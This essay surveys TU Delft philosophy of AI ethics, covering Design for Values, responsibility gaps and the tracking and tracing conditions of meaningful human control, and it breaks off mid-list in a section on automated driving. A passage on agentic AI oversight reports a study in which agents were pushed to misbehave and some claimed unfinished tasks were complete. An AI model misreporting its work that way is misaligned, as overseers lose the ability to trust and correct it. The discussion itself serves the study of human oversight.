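# AI ethics and meaningful human control at TU Delft

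## Designing for values and the problem of responsibility gaps

Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) is a public university of engineering and science in the Netherlands. Philosophers in its department of Values, Technology and Innovation base much of their work on the idea that a technology's specification should include moral requirements from the start. TU Delft's best-known contribution to AI ethics is an account of "meaningful human control", which means control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) presented this account as a set of design requirements. The account builds on a method for turning values into specifications and responds to the worry that nobody can be held responsible for harm caused by machines that learn.

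Jeroen van den Hoven is professor of ethics and technology at Delft and scientific director of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. According to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, he was the founding director of the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology from 2007 to 2013, started the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation, and is a permanent member of the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. In 2024 he joined a global commission on responsible AI in the military domain. He also edits the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which has published some sharp criticism of the Delft position.

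Filippo Santoni de Sio trained in moral and legal philosophy in Turin and worked at Delft from 2012 to 2024, rising from postdoc to associate professor. He is now a full professor at TU Eindhoven. He was also rapporteur of the European Commission's expert group on the ethics of self-driving cars, which may help explain why so many examples in this literature are about driving.

### From value-sensitive design to Design for Values

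Value-sensitive design is a method for turning moral values into design requirements from the start. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) recounts that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed it since the 1980s in the study of human–computer interaction. The method assumes that technology is not neutral, because a design makes some actions easy for users and others hard, so part of a product's moral effect is set before anyone uses it.

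Friedman's method combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the people a technology will affect and the values at stake. In the empirical one, they use interviews, surveys or prototypes to find out what those people need and fear. In the technical one, they build and evaluate solutions. Designers go back and forth between the three, since a prototype may expose a conflict that nobody foresaw.

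The Delft version is called Design for Values. It is partly an umbrella term for Friedman's method and related approaches such as privacy-by-design, and van den Hoven, Vermaas and van de Poel produced a handbook on it in 2015. The Delft version also differs from Friedman's on what counts as a value. Friedman and her co-author David Hendry define values as the things that matter to people in life, especially the ethical ones. Van de Poel accepts this as a working definition but points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that this does not make discrimination valuable. He thinks designers should aim at what people have reason to value, which a survey alone cannot determine.

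Engineers can learn very little about what to build from a word like "privacy". Van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 to address this problem. It has values at the top, norms in the middle (the properties or capabilities the technology should have) and design requirements at the bottom. Delft Design for Values (2018) notes that one of his examples was a chicken husbandry system.

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) uses privacy as an example. In a given context, the people affected might interpret privacy as a set of norms, namely that they give informed consent to the processing of their data, that the data stay confidential, and that they can have the data erased. Designers then turn these norms into requirements. Informed consent becomes positive opt-in, so the system may not process any data until the person has explicitly agreed. Confidentiality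 becomes homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting them. Such requirements can be tested, for example by opening an account, withholding consent and looking for any sign of processing.

Going up the hierarchy, each level exists "for the sake of" the one above, opt-in for the sake of consent and consent for the sake of privacy. But the steps are not deductions. Aizenberg and van den Hoven stress that the same norms could be insufficient, or simply irrelevant, in another context. Van de Poel makes the point vivid with a health app:

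- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store them anonymously where possible and delete them after a time.
- If privacy means control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what and can change their minds, and a database that keeps track of those decisions.
- If privacy means contextual integrity (the idea that medical data may properly flow to a doctor and not to an employer), designers must establish the norms for each flow beforehand and build them in.

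An app could satisfy the first reading but not the second. A system can therefore pass every test at the bottom of the hierarchy without realizing the value at the top. Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embeds the values its designers intended.

Non-discrimination is harder still. A hiring algorithm can discriminate even without data on sex and ethnic origin, so a requirement to exclude those attributes is easy to test but not enough. Aizenberg and van den Hoven therefore direct designers to earlier choices: what the system predicts (such as who counts as a "good employee"), how people labelled the training examples, which communities the data cover badly, and which features the system uses. They also want the people whom the system judges to be able to understand and contest a decision. They don't give a finished list of requirements because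 they think the affected people have to help write it. A follow-up project at TU Delft, also titled *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, has applied the approach to how job seekers represent themselves.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven say that if no available design meets the norms, the hierarchy shows exactly which norms and rights would be compromised, and the responsible decision is to keep AI out of that setting. They compare this to certification for aircraft and bridges.

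### Whose values, and what if they conflict?

Critics have attacked the approach from opposite directions. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it lacks a normative basis, while Alan Borning and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that it assumes universal values too readily. Van de Poel replies that both criticisms reflect the situation designers work in, where people disagree about values and nobody is certain which moral theory is true. He thinks it would be unwise to tie a design method to one theory. Aizenberg and van den Hoven commit to specific top-level values, namely dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. They take these from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights because it is the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values that EU member states have, and they allow that other cultures may choose differently.

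This is a reasonable answer at the top of the hierarchy. It helps much less lower down, where people with their own interests decide what "privacy" will mean in a product. Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask who determines the appropriate stakeholders and how anyone would know that those stakeholders had reached consensus, but they leave both questions open. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect what the powerful parties wanted, at the expense of marginalised people and future generations. As a remedy, he prefers deliberation towards what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a set of requirements while still disagreeing, to some extent, about the values behind them.

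Values also conflict with each other, even for a single designer. A lighter car burns less fuel but has less room for safety features. Van de Poel lists four ways to proceed. Designers can put the values on a common scale and maximise the total, as in cost–benefit analysis. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can look for another legitimate way to specify one of the values that removes the conflict. Or they can invent a new option that reduces the conflict. A prominent Dutch example is the storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt estuary, which stays open to let the tide through and closes when a flood threatens. A permanent dam would have sacrificed the estuary's ecology for safety. Students from Delft and Wageningen proposed the barrier in 1972.

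Such solutions are not always available, and there is little evidence that the whole method works. Van de Poel finds few good examples in which designers followed it from start to finish while addressing several values and someone then systematically evaluated the result.

### Matthias's dilemma

People value responsibility, but AI can make it hard to assign. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could know about it and control it. Machines that keep learning from their surroundings after release behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. The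 machine cannot be blamed either, because it is not a moral agent.

Matthias thought society then had only two options. It could use learning machines and give up on holding anyone responsible for what the machines do, or it could preserve responsibility by not using them. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, and it has shaped the debate about them ever since.

### Four gaps instead of one

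Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described one of several problems, because "responsibility" has more than one meaning and AI threatens each kind for different reasons. In this broad sense, a responsibility gap arises when an AI system contributes to an outcome and no one takes responsibility for it or can properly be held responsible.

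Matthias himself wrote about culpability, which is blameworthiness for a wrong on the basis of intention, knowledge or control. A culpability gap arises when people act wrongly but all have a good excuse. For example, an automated car might have an avoidable crash that no one involved could have predicted or prevented alone. Those involved include the driver, the carmaker, a software supplier, perhaps a machine-learning supplier, other drivers whose data feed the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Systems that learn and are opaque make this problem worse, but bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms that no single person caused, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will go without compensation, and that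 the public, with no legitimate target for its anger, will turn cynical or find a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the milder duty to explain one's reasons and actions to others when they ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis and cannot tell the patient why it reached its conclusion. The system's designers may not be able to either. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse because firms keep even intelligible systems closed to their users. The loss is partly practical, since exchanging reasons builds trust and makes people more careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also see a deeper loss, because they regard giving reasons as part of what makes someone a reflective person among others.

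The duty to explain one's actions becomes public accountability when a public official owes the explanation to a forum that can question and sanction them. In benefits offices, case officers used to meet citizens and exercise discretion. Automation moves that discretion to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors that voters cannot remove. Data also pick up errors as they pass between agencies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their example from Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors for American states who could not or would not explain failures in their welfare allocation systems. A citizen who receives a wrong decision may not find out whom to ask, and democratic control over the agency weakens.

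The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to pursue shared goals and prevent harm before it happens. It arises when people don't recognize that duty or lack the skill or will to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that their effects on privacy or political freedom are not her responsibility. They trace such attitudes partly to the position of engineers, who may not know whether to think of themselves as scientists, technicians or business people. The resulting harm falls on everyone whose rights and interests the product affects.

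The last gap differs in kind from the rest and stretches the meaning of "gap". Nobody doubts that the manager is responsible, but she fails to act on it. This is an old and ordinary human failing, and one could object that calling it a "gap" adds little. Still, the label is useful for pointing out that a company can have clear liability rules and full documentation and still employ nobody who thinks that preventing harm is their job.

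### Against fatalism, deflationism and solutionism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the usual responses are too narrow to address all four problems. They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists because both treat the gap as new and intractable. They reply that the gap is not entirely new, given the problem of many hands, and that nobody has ruled out shrinking it by better designing the whole system of people, rules and machines.

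Deflationists hold that there is no real problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made the most careful case in 2016, arguing that society already accepts that no one is to blame when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. It can accept the same of AI, provided that the technology lowers the overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable. But engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge looks like, while reasonable care for learning systems is still in dispute, so the proposal comes close to assuming what it should prove. They also distrust a threshold that sounds like a matter for experts. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on professional opinion, because a profession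 can be too conservative or protect its own members.

Solutionism is the belief that one new tool, technical or legal, will be enough. The technical tool is explainable AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it is not sufficient, because an explanation that a few specialists can extract long after an accident gave nobody the ability to prevent it. They also argue that it is not always necessary, because a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon into a mission is culpable for the civilians it kills, however opaque the weapon. Legal tools include no-fault compensation and legal personhood for machines. These may get victims paid, but they leave open who did wrong, they don't cover risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and a rich company can treat the fines as a cost. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would keep both kinds of tool as parts of a larger remedy, design for meaningful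 human control.

### Do the gaps exist?

The commander is an awkward example for the argument that culpability gaps exist. If someone who knowingly deploys an unpredictable machine is to blame for the result, then unpredictability is no excuse, and it is hard to say when a gap would ever arise. Königs (2022) bases his attack on this point in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He imagines an engineer who designs, builds and operates an autonomous vehicle by herself. Once she sends it out, she can neither control nor predict it, and it injures bystanders. She made no effort to anticipate the risks, so she was negligent and is plainly to blame. The same would hold if she had been reckless or malicious. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took due care.

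Believers in responsibility gaps must therefore either claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even negligence, which is very implausible, or specify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Königs thinks nobody has specified such conduct. He then turns to the fear that these gaps remove the incentive to take care, quoting Santoni de Sio and Mecacci as an example. If careless people never escape blame, they still have that incentive.

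This seems right as a reply to the simple form of the incentive argument, but it is less clear how much of the culpability gap it removes. Königs gives his engineer sole charge of the vehicle to exclude the problem of many hands, which accounts for much of the difficulty in assigning blame for Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's crash. He expects some of his findings to carry over to such cases but does not show that they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also say that what counts as "due care" is unsettled for AI. Königs discusses only blame, so his argument does not address the other three gaps.

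Khomkhunsorn denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Some harms are blameless, such as the death of a pedestrian who darts in front of an attentive driver at a lawful speed. For the remaining cases, Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias required too much control for responsibility. Indirect control is enough because people design the system, assign its tasks, supervise it and can step in, so an unacceptable harm points to a failure by one of them. Khomkhunsorn worries that operators over-trust reliable machines, stop watching them, lose their skills and come to feel that the outcome is not theirs.

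The second half of this is a useful correction because it traces the neglected gaps to observed human behaviour. The first half proves less than it seems to. It borrows its idea of control from the Delft account, which Khomkhunsorn says secures someone to blame "at least theoretically". That works for systems whose makers arranged control in that way, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that many makers do not. They offer meaningful human control as the way to close a gap, so their account is hardly evidence that the gap never existed.

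Other critics think the debate should focus on a different problem. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that harm from such machines is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the main problem as a "control gap", in which a machine exercises less control than it should and so imposes unacceptable risk. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

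In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Herman Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the defective concept of a responsibility gap into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not distributed as it should be.

The distinction matters in the car crash because the two kinds of gap need different remedies. If one supplier was careless but investigators cannot establish which, the problem is epistemic, and record-keeping would help. If every party was careful but none had the means to prevent the crash, better records would change nothing, and someone has to redistribute control. The term "culpability gap" covers both cases and so hides this difference. The welfare claimant who cannot find out whom to ask also faces something close to an epistemic gap. The doctor's case fits the distinction badly,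 because her patient knows whom to ask but she has no answer to give. The IT manager's case also fits badly, because her identity and her control over the product are clear, and she would have to change her view of what her job is.

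## The tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" is older than the Delft account. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, on British weapon systems. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after launch. Article 36 held that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

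The principle of meaningful human control appealed to people with different worries. Some doubted that a machine could tell a combatant from a civilian or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Others thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, even if it decided well, or feared that nobody would be held responsible for war crimes. But as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven pointed out, there was no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, so lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules from it.

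Governments still have no agreed rules on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 a week of talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement does not commit any country to binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

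### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think meaningful human control requires more than a person "in the loop", meaning someone who must approve the machine's actions or can stop them. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the part that matters most morally. Or they may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button whenever a light goes on. Even someone whose deliberate actions make a difference may be unable to respond properly under pressure, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

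The law already recognises some of this. Strict liability requires only a causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could appoint someone to take the blame for a weapon, but if that person lacked these, punishment would be unfair and prosecutors would struggle to secure it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophy of free will, which asks what kind of control makes people responsible for their actions. Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility requires a special human power to escape ordinary causes, which makes it hard to see how anyone could be responsible for a decision left to a machine. Sceptics hold that nobody is ever responsible. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes if they have the right kind of control. The Delft account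 builds on a compatibilist theory because it leaves room for responsibility when a machine stands between a person and the result.

### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing conditions draw on the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

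The mechanism behind a person's action responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of situations, it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that she ought to go out, and still be unable to. Her mechanism does not respond to reasons in this sense, so she has an excuse. This condition concerns the mechanism's dispositions, so the person need not have been able to bring about the alternative situations herself.

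A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on proper evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react to her morally. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter is still responsible for the decision. The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own excludes brainwashing, where the victim's behaviour may respond very well to someone else's reasons.

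Fischer and Ravizza were writing about processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from recent philosophy of mind the idea that thinking can extend into tools, and they treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their account relies on this step to turn conditions on a mind into conditions on a socio-technical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

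### The tracking condition

Tracking adapts the requirement that a mechanism respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this requirement more exact using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final sees that Federer is about to beat Nadal, leaves the room, and returns to see Federer serving for the match. She switches off the television, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

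Nozick concluded that a person who knows something must have a true belief that also satisfies two subjunctive conditionals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different:

- If the claim were false, she would not believe it.
- If the claim were true, she would believe it.

If a targeting system takes her place and the claim is that there are children at the target, the system should report children if there are any and not otherwise. This has to hold in situations that have never come up, so a good record so far is not enough.

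The paper's clearest illustration is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. To track wolves, it would have to meet three requirements:

- When someone shows it a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If someone showed it a husky, in snow or on grass, it would not answer "wolf".
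- If someone showed it a wolf, in snow or on grass, it would answer "wolf".

The classifier meets the first requirement on the usual pictures, but it fails the second when a husky is pictured in snow and presumably fails the third when a wolf is pictured on grass.

Under meaningful human control, a system must track people's moral reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives rather than children, the commander's reasons could change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. The tracking condition therefore requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect.

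The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose, so they may be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the operator. It also sets no level of reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect the required level to vary. A care robot, for example, would have to respond to signs of distress more readily than a robot in a shop. Designers can also restrict where a system operates so that it encounters fewer situations it cannot handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the weapons of 2018 fell short on an open battlefield, because a weapon there would have to distinguish civilians from those who seem to have joined the fighting.

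### The tracing condition

Philosophers speak of tracing when someone is responsible for an outcome because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea instead, responsibility would trace back to that person.

With complex machines, responsibility must often be traced through several people. Van den Hoven had earlier argued that a pilot should check in advance whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and then cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because of the earlier failure. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably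 easy.

The tracing condition combines this idea with Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet both of these clauses:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

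The same person has to meet both. An organisation cannot add one employee's knowledge to another's sense of duty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between two camps in the weapons debate. Peter Asaro and others wanted a human operator to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, writing on NATO in 2016, replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require being close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that commanders know enough. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can operate lawfully on that battlefield, whether the enemy could take over its software, and whether staff could shut it down at once. A procedure that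 requires a general to know all this may not ensure that she does.

### Two hard cases

In the paper's first test case, a commander uses a weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack that brings her a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that both conditions are met. The tracing condition is easily met, since the commander understands the weapon and her own role. The tracking condition is also met, they say, because the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the features of the battlefield that she cares about. They therefore accept that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good, and that a controlled system can serve bad ends.

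They are surely right that the commander is responsible. But their verdict on tracking is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which refers to the *relevant* moral reasons. They say that deciding which reasons are relevant is a normative question. The laws of war seem relevant if anything is, and this weapon does not respond to them. If a commander's wish to win is enough to meet the tracking condition, almost any weapon that works as its user intends will meet it.

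Nobody intends harm in the other case. The programmers know the weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume the commanders will take it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon's abilities. Tracing fails because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

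The wording is a problem here too, because the definition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand", and the programmers could probably have worked out that people might blame them. The case fails the tracing condition only if tracing requires people to accept their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend this, since they say that tracing should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and not just help to find a culprit afterwards. A critic like Königs could add that programmers who know of a dangerous limit and do not warn anyone are negligent, so there is someone to blame. The case works better as an example of a gap in active responsibility.

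### Whose reasons, and of what kind?

Veluwenkamp (2022) found that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons, which bears directly on the unlawful attack. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Much of the later work on meaningful human control describes the reasons to track as intentions and plans, and so treats them as motivating reasons.

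Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because guidance control depends on normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If the Delft account draws its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza, it has to follow them here. This gives a more natural result for the unlawful attack than the 2018 verdict. The weapon fails the tracking condition, because there were decisive reasons against the attack, and the commander is still to blame.

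The correction creates a new problem, though. Some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its defenders give tracking an important role in this, because they hold that the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
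3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator and the designer have the same reasons, so tracking cannot single out either of them.

The account is then incompatible with a popular family of moral theories. Veluwenkamp identifies three possible responses. Its defenders could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit an engineering framework to one side of an old dispute in ethics. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support from Fischer and Ravizza's work. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge whether the system behaves as it should. He prefers the last option, which also handles the case of the unlawful attack well.

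In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to save the tracking condition by arguing that the reasons a system should track come from the roles of the person it acts for. A supervisor, unlike a stranger, has a duty to mentor her students. Even if a duty of confidentiality rests on reasons that everyone shares, it applies to her as a member of her institution. I doubt this would persuade a utilitarian, who could reply that her role only explains why it was her job to instruct the system. That is a fact about who did what, which tracing already covers. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply works only where a system acts for someone in an identifiable role.

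Kozlovski (2025) raises a different objection to Veluwenkamp in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One could answer that a passenger's freedom to choose a destination is itself a strong normative reason. It is harder to say where that freedom ends, since Kozlovski agrees that the car may refuse a passenger who wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge.

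### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that a system could track all the right reasons and those reasons could still fail to determine what it should do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, yet they are not equally good, because a slightly higher salary for lawyers would break an exact tie but need not settle this choice.

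This is a problem for tracking because a system is supposed to act on the overall balance of reasons. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Justice, deterrence and reconciliation all matter. A developer could give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but Kozlovski finds this absurd, because the three may share no common unit of measurement.

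The problem for tracing appears when someone has to explain a decision. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and either choice would have been reasonable. The doctor can cite A's age or general health, but B also has points in their favor, so this does not explain why A came first. She may also be reluctant to overrule a recommendation she cannot fault, and gradually stop seeing the decision as her own.

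Kozlovski suggests some remedies but leaves them for future research. A system could detect such cases and pass them to a person, designers could choose one exact reading of a vague criterion in advance, or they could build on Ruth Chang's theory that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Passing the case to a person seems closest to the spirit of the Delft account, although people would again have to do much of the work if these cases are as common as Kozlovski believes. A doctor choosing without software could not give a decisive reason for A either, but she could stand behind the choice as her own, which is what tracing is meant to protect.

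### Can the conditions hold for AI agents?

AI agents pursue a goal through long chains of actions with little supervision, so there is often no single decision for a person to control. Baum and colleagues imagine a research leader whose agent sorts her mail, answers routine messages and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. There is a decent reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. She would object to this if she saw it. Approving every message herself would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a review of the totals would come too late.

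Their solution is to set out in advance much of what the agent should track. The research leader writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the wider considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She then repeatedly reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda. The agent tracks the agenda if changing the agenda would change its behaviour. A list of fixed rules would not be enough, because new facts can override a default. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

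Baum and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability. The research leader must answer for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She can justify or excuse what happened, and blame becomes an issue only if she can do neither. If her agenda was reasonable and the agent failed to follow it, the provider must answer. The neglected student would then at least have someone to ask. This view still identifies no culprit when everyone took due care, so it addresses the accountability gap more than the culpability gap.

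Current agents may not be able to meet these demands. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to make agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that a task was complete when it was not. Baum and colleagues say that if a high-risk system cannot meet the requirements, its deployment should wait. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. They restrict the account to a single human overseer, leaving out oversight by several people or by an institution. This is a serious restriction, since companies and public agencies are obvious users of such systems.

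### Human Freedom in the Age of AI

A system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends outside war as well. An employer could fully understand the software that monitors the staff, accept responsibility for it, and use it to treat them badly. By the 2018 paper's judgment about the commander, that software would be under meaningful human control. *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* (Santoni de Sio, 2024) places the theory of control within a wider argument about freedom at work, in daily life and in politics.

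Santoni de Sio identifies a separate risk in each area. At work, AI gives employers new ways to control people, which can lead to domination and exploitation. In republican political philosophy, domination means living under someone else's unchecked power, even if that person uses it kindly. He discusses the exploitation of internet users under the same heading, although they are not employees. In daily life, AI may weaken people's capacity to control their decisions and be responsible for them. This part of the book discusses the four responsibility gaps and meaningful human control, and includes a chapter on the social dimensions of control. In politics, AI may give governments and technology companies more power to steer public debate, and so undermine free and inclusive participation.

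His remedy in all three areas is to design AI systems that promote workers' freedom, strengthen human control and responsibility, and support an active democracy. The chapters on democracy cover deliberation, experimentation, and postcolonial and "more-than-human" design.

Before he turns to design, Santoni de Sio devotes a chapter to the limits of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. Supporters often propose it as an answer to automation, and it could help people leave bad jobs. But it would not change how software manages the people who stay, who answers for an automated decision, or who shapes political debate online. Design can affect all three directly, but the employer who buys a system often has the most to lose from a design that protects workers, so someone else, such as a legislator or a trade union, would probably have to insist on it.

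## Turning the account into engineering requirements

The tracking and tracing conditions set out what human control requires, but an engineer cannot build a car from them. Delft researchers first took up this problem for automated driving. Experts at a series of Dutch seminars had already advised that people should always keep control over how a self-driving vehicle behaves, according to Connekt's *‘Meaningful human control’ should ground moral choices re automated driving* (2016). From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded a Delft project called Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems, which aimed to develop the theory and derive design guidelines for vehicles and institutions. Philosophers worked on who should have control, psychologists on what drivers can do, and traffic engineers on how to model it.

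SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* names Toyota, DAF Trucks and the transport company Transdev among the participants, along with the Dutch authorities that approve vehicles and license drivers. The project's three use cases, according to TU Delft, were "dual-mode" cars that switch between human and automated driving, driverless pods, and platoons of trucks.

### Why holding the wheel is not enough

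Traffic psychologists often use John Michon's 1985 model, which divides driving into three levels. Strategic planning covers decisions about the trip, such as going home. Tactical manoeuvring covers actions such as overtaking, and operational control covers steering, braking and accelerating. Each level constrains the one below it.

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argued that this model described driving well but set too weak a standard for control. A person who only chose the destination could count as controlling the car, even if she did not understand how it would get there. Software that steers would also count as a controller, although only humans can be responsible for what goes wrong.

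They therefore extended Michon's levels into a "proximity scale" of reasons. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are at the near end. Plans, such as getting home safely, are further away, and laws, social norms and values are further still. The more distant, or distal, reasons are usually more complex and take effect through proximal ones. The scale also helps identify who might be in control. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, while designers, lawmakers and society hold more distal ones.

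Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. The car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver did not intervene. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it did respond to his proximal intentions. But it could not act on his plan to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor his inability to step in. He had ignored several warnings, after which a better system might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

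A driver who is steering can lack meaningful control for the same reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine Lucy, who distrusts her autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. She intends to keep going straight because she does not know that a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car overrides her and swerves around the wreck. The car is then responding to her plan to get home safely, so more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

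Her car follows two rules:

- Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
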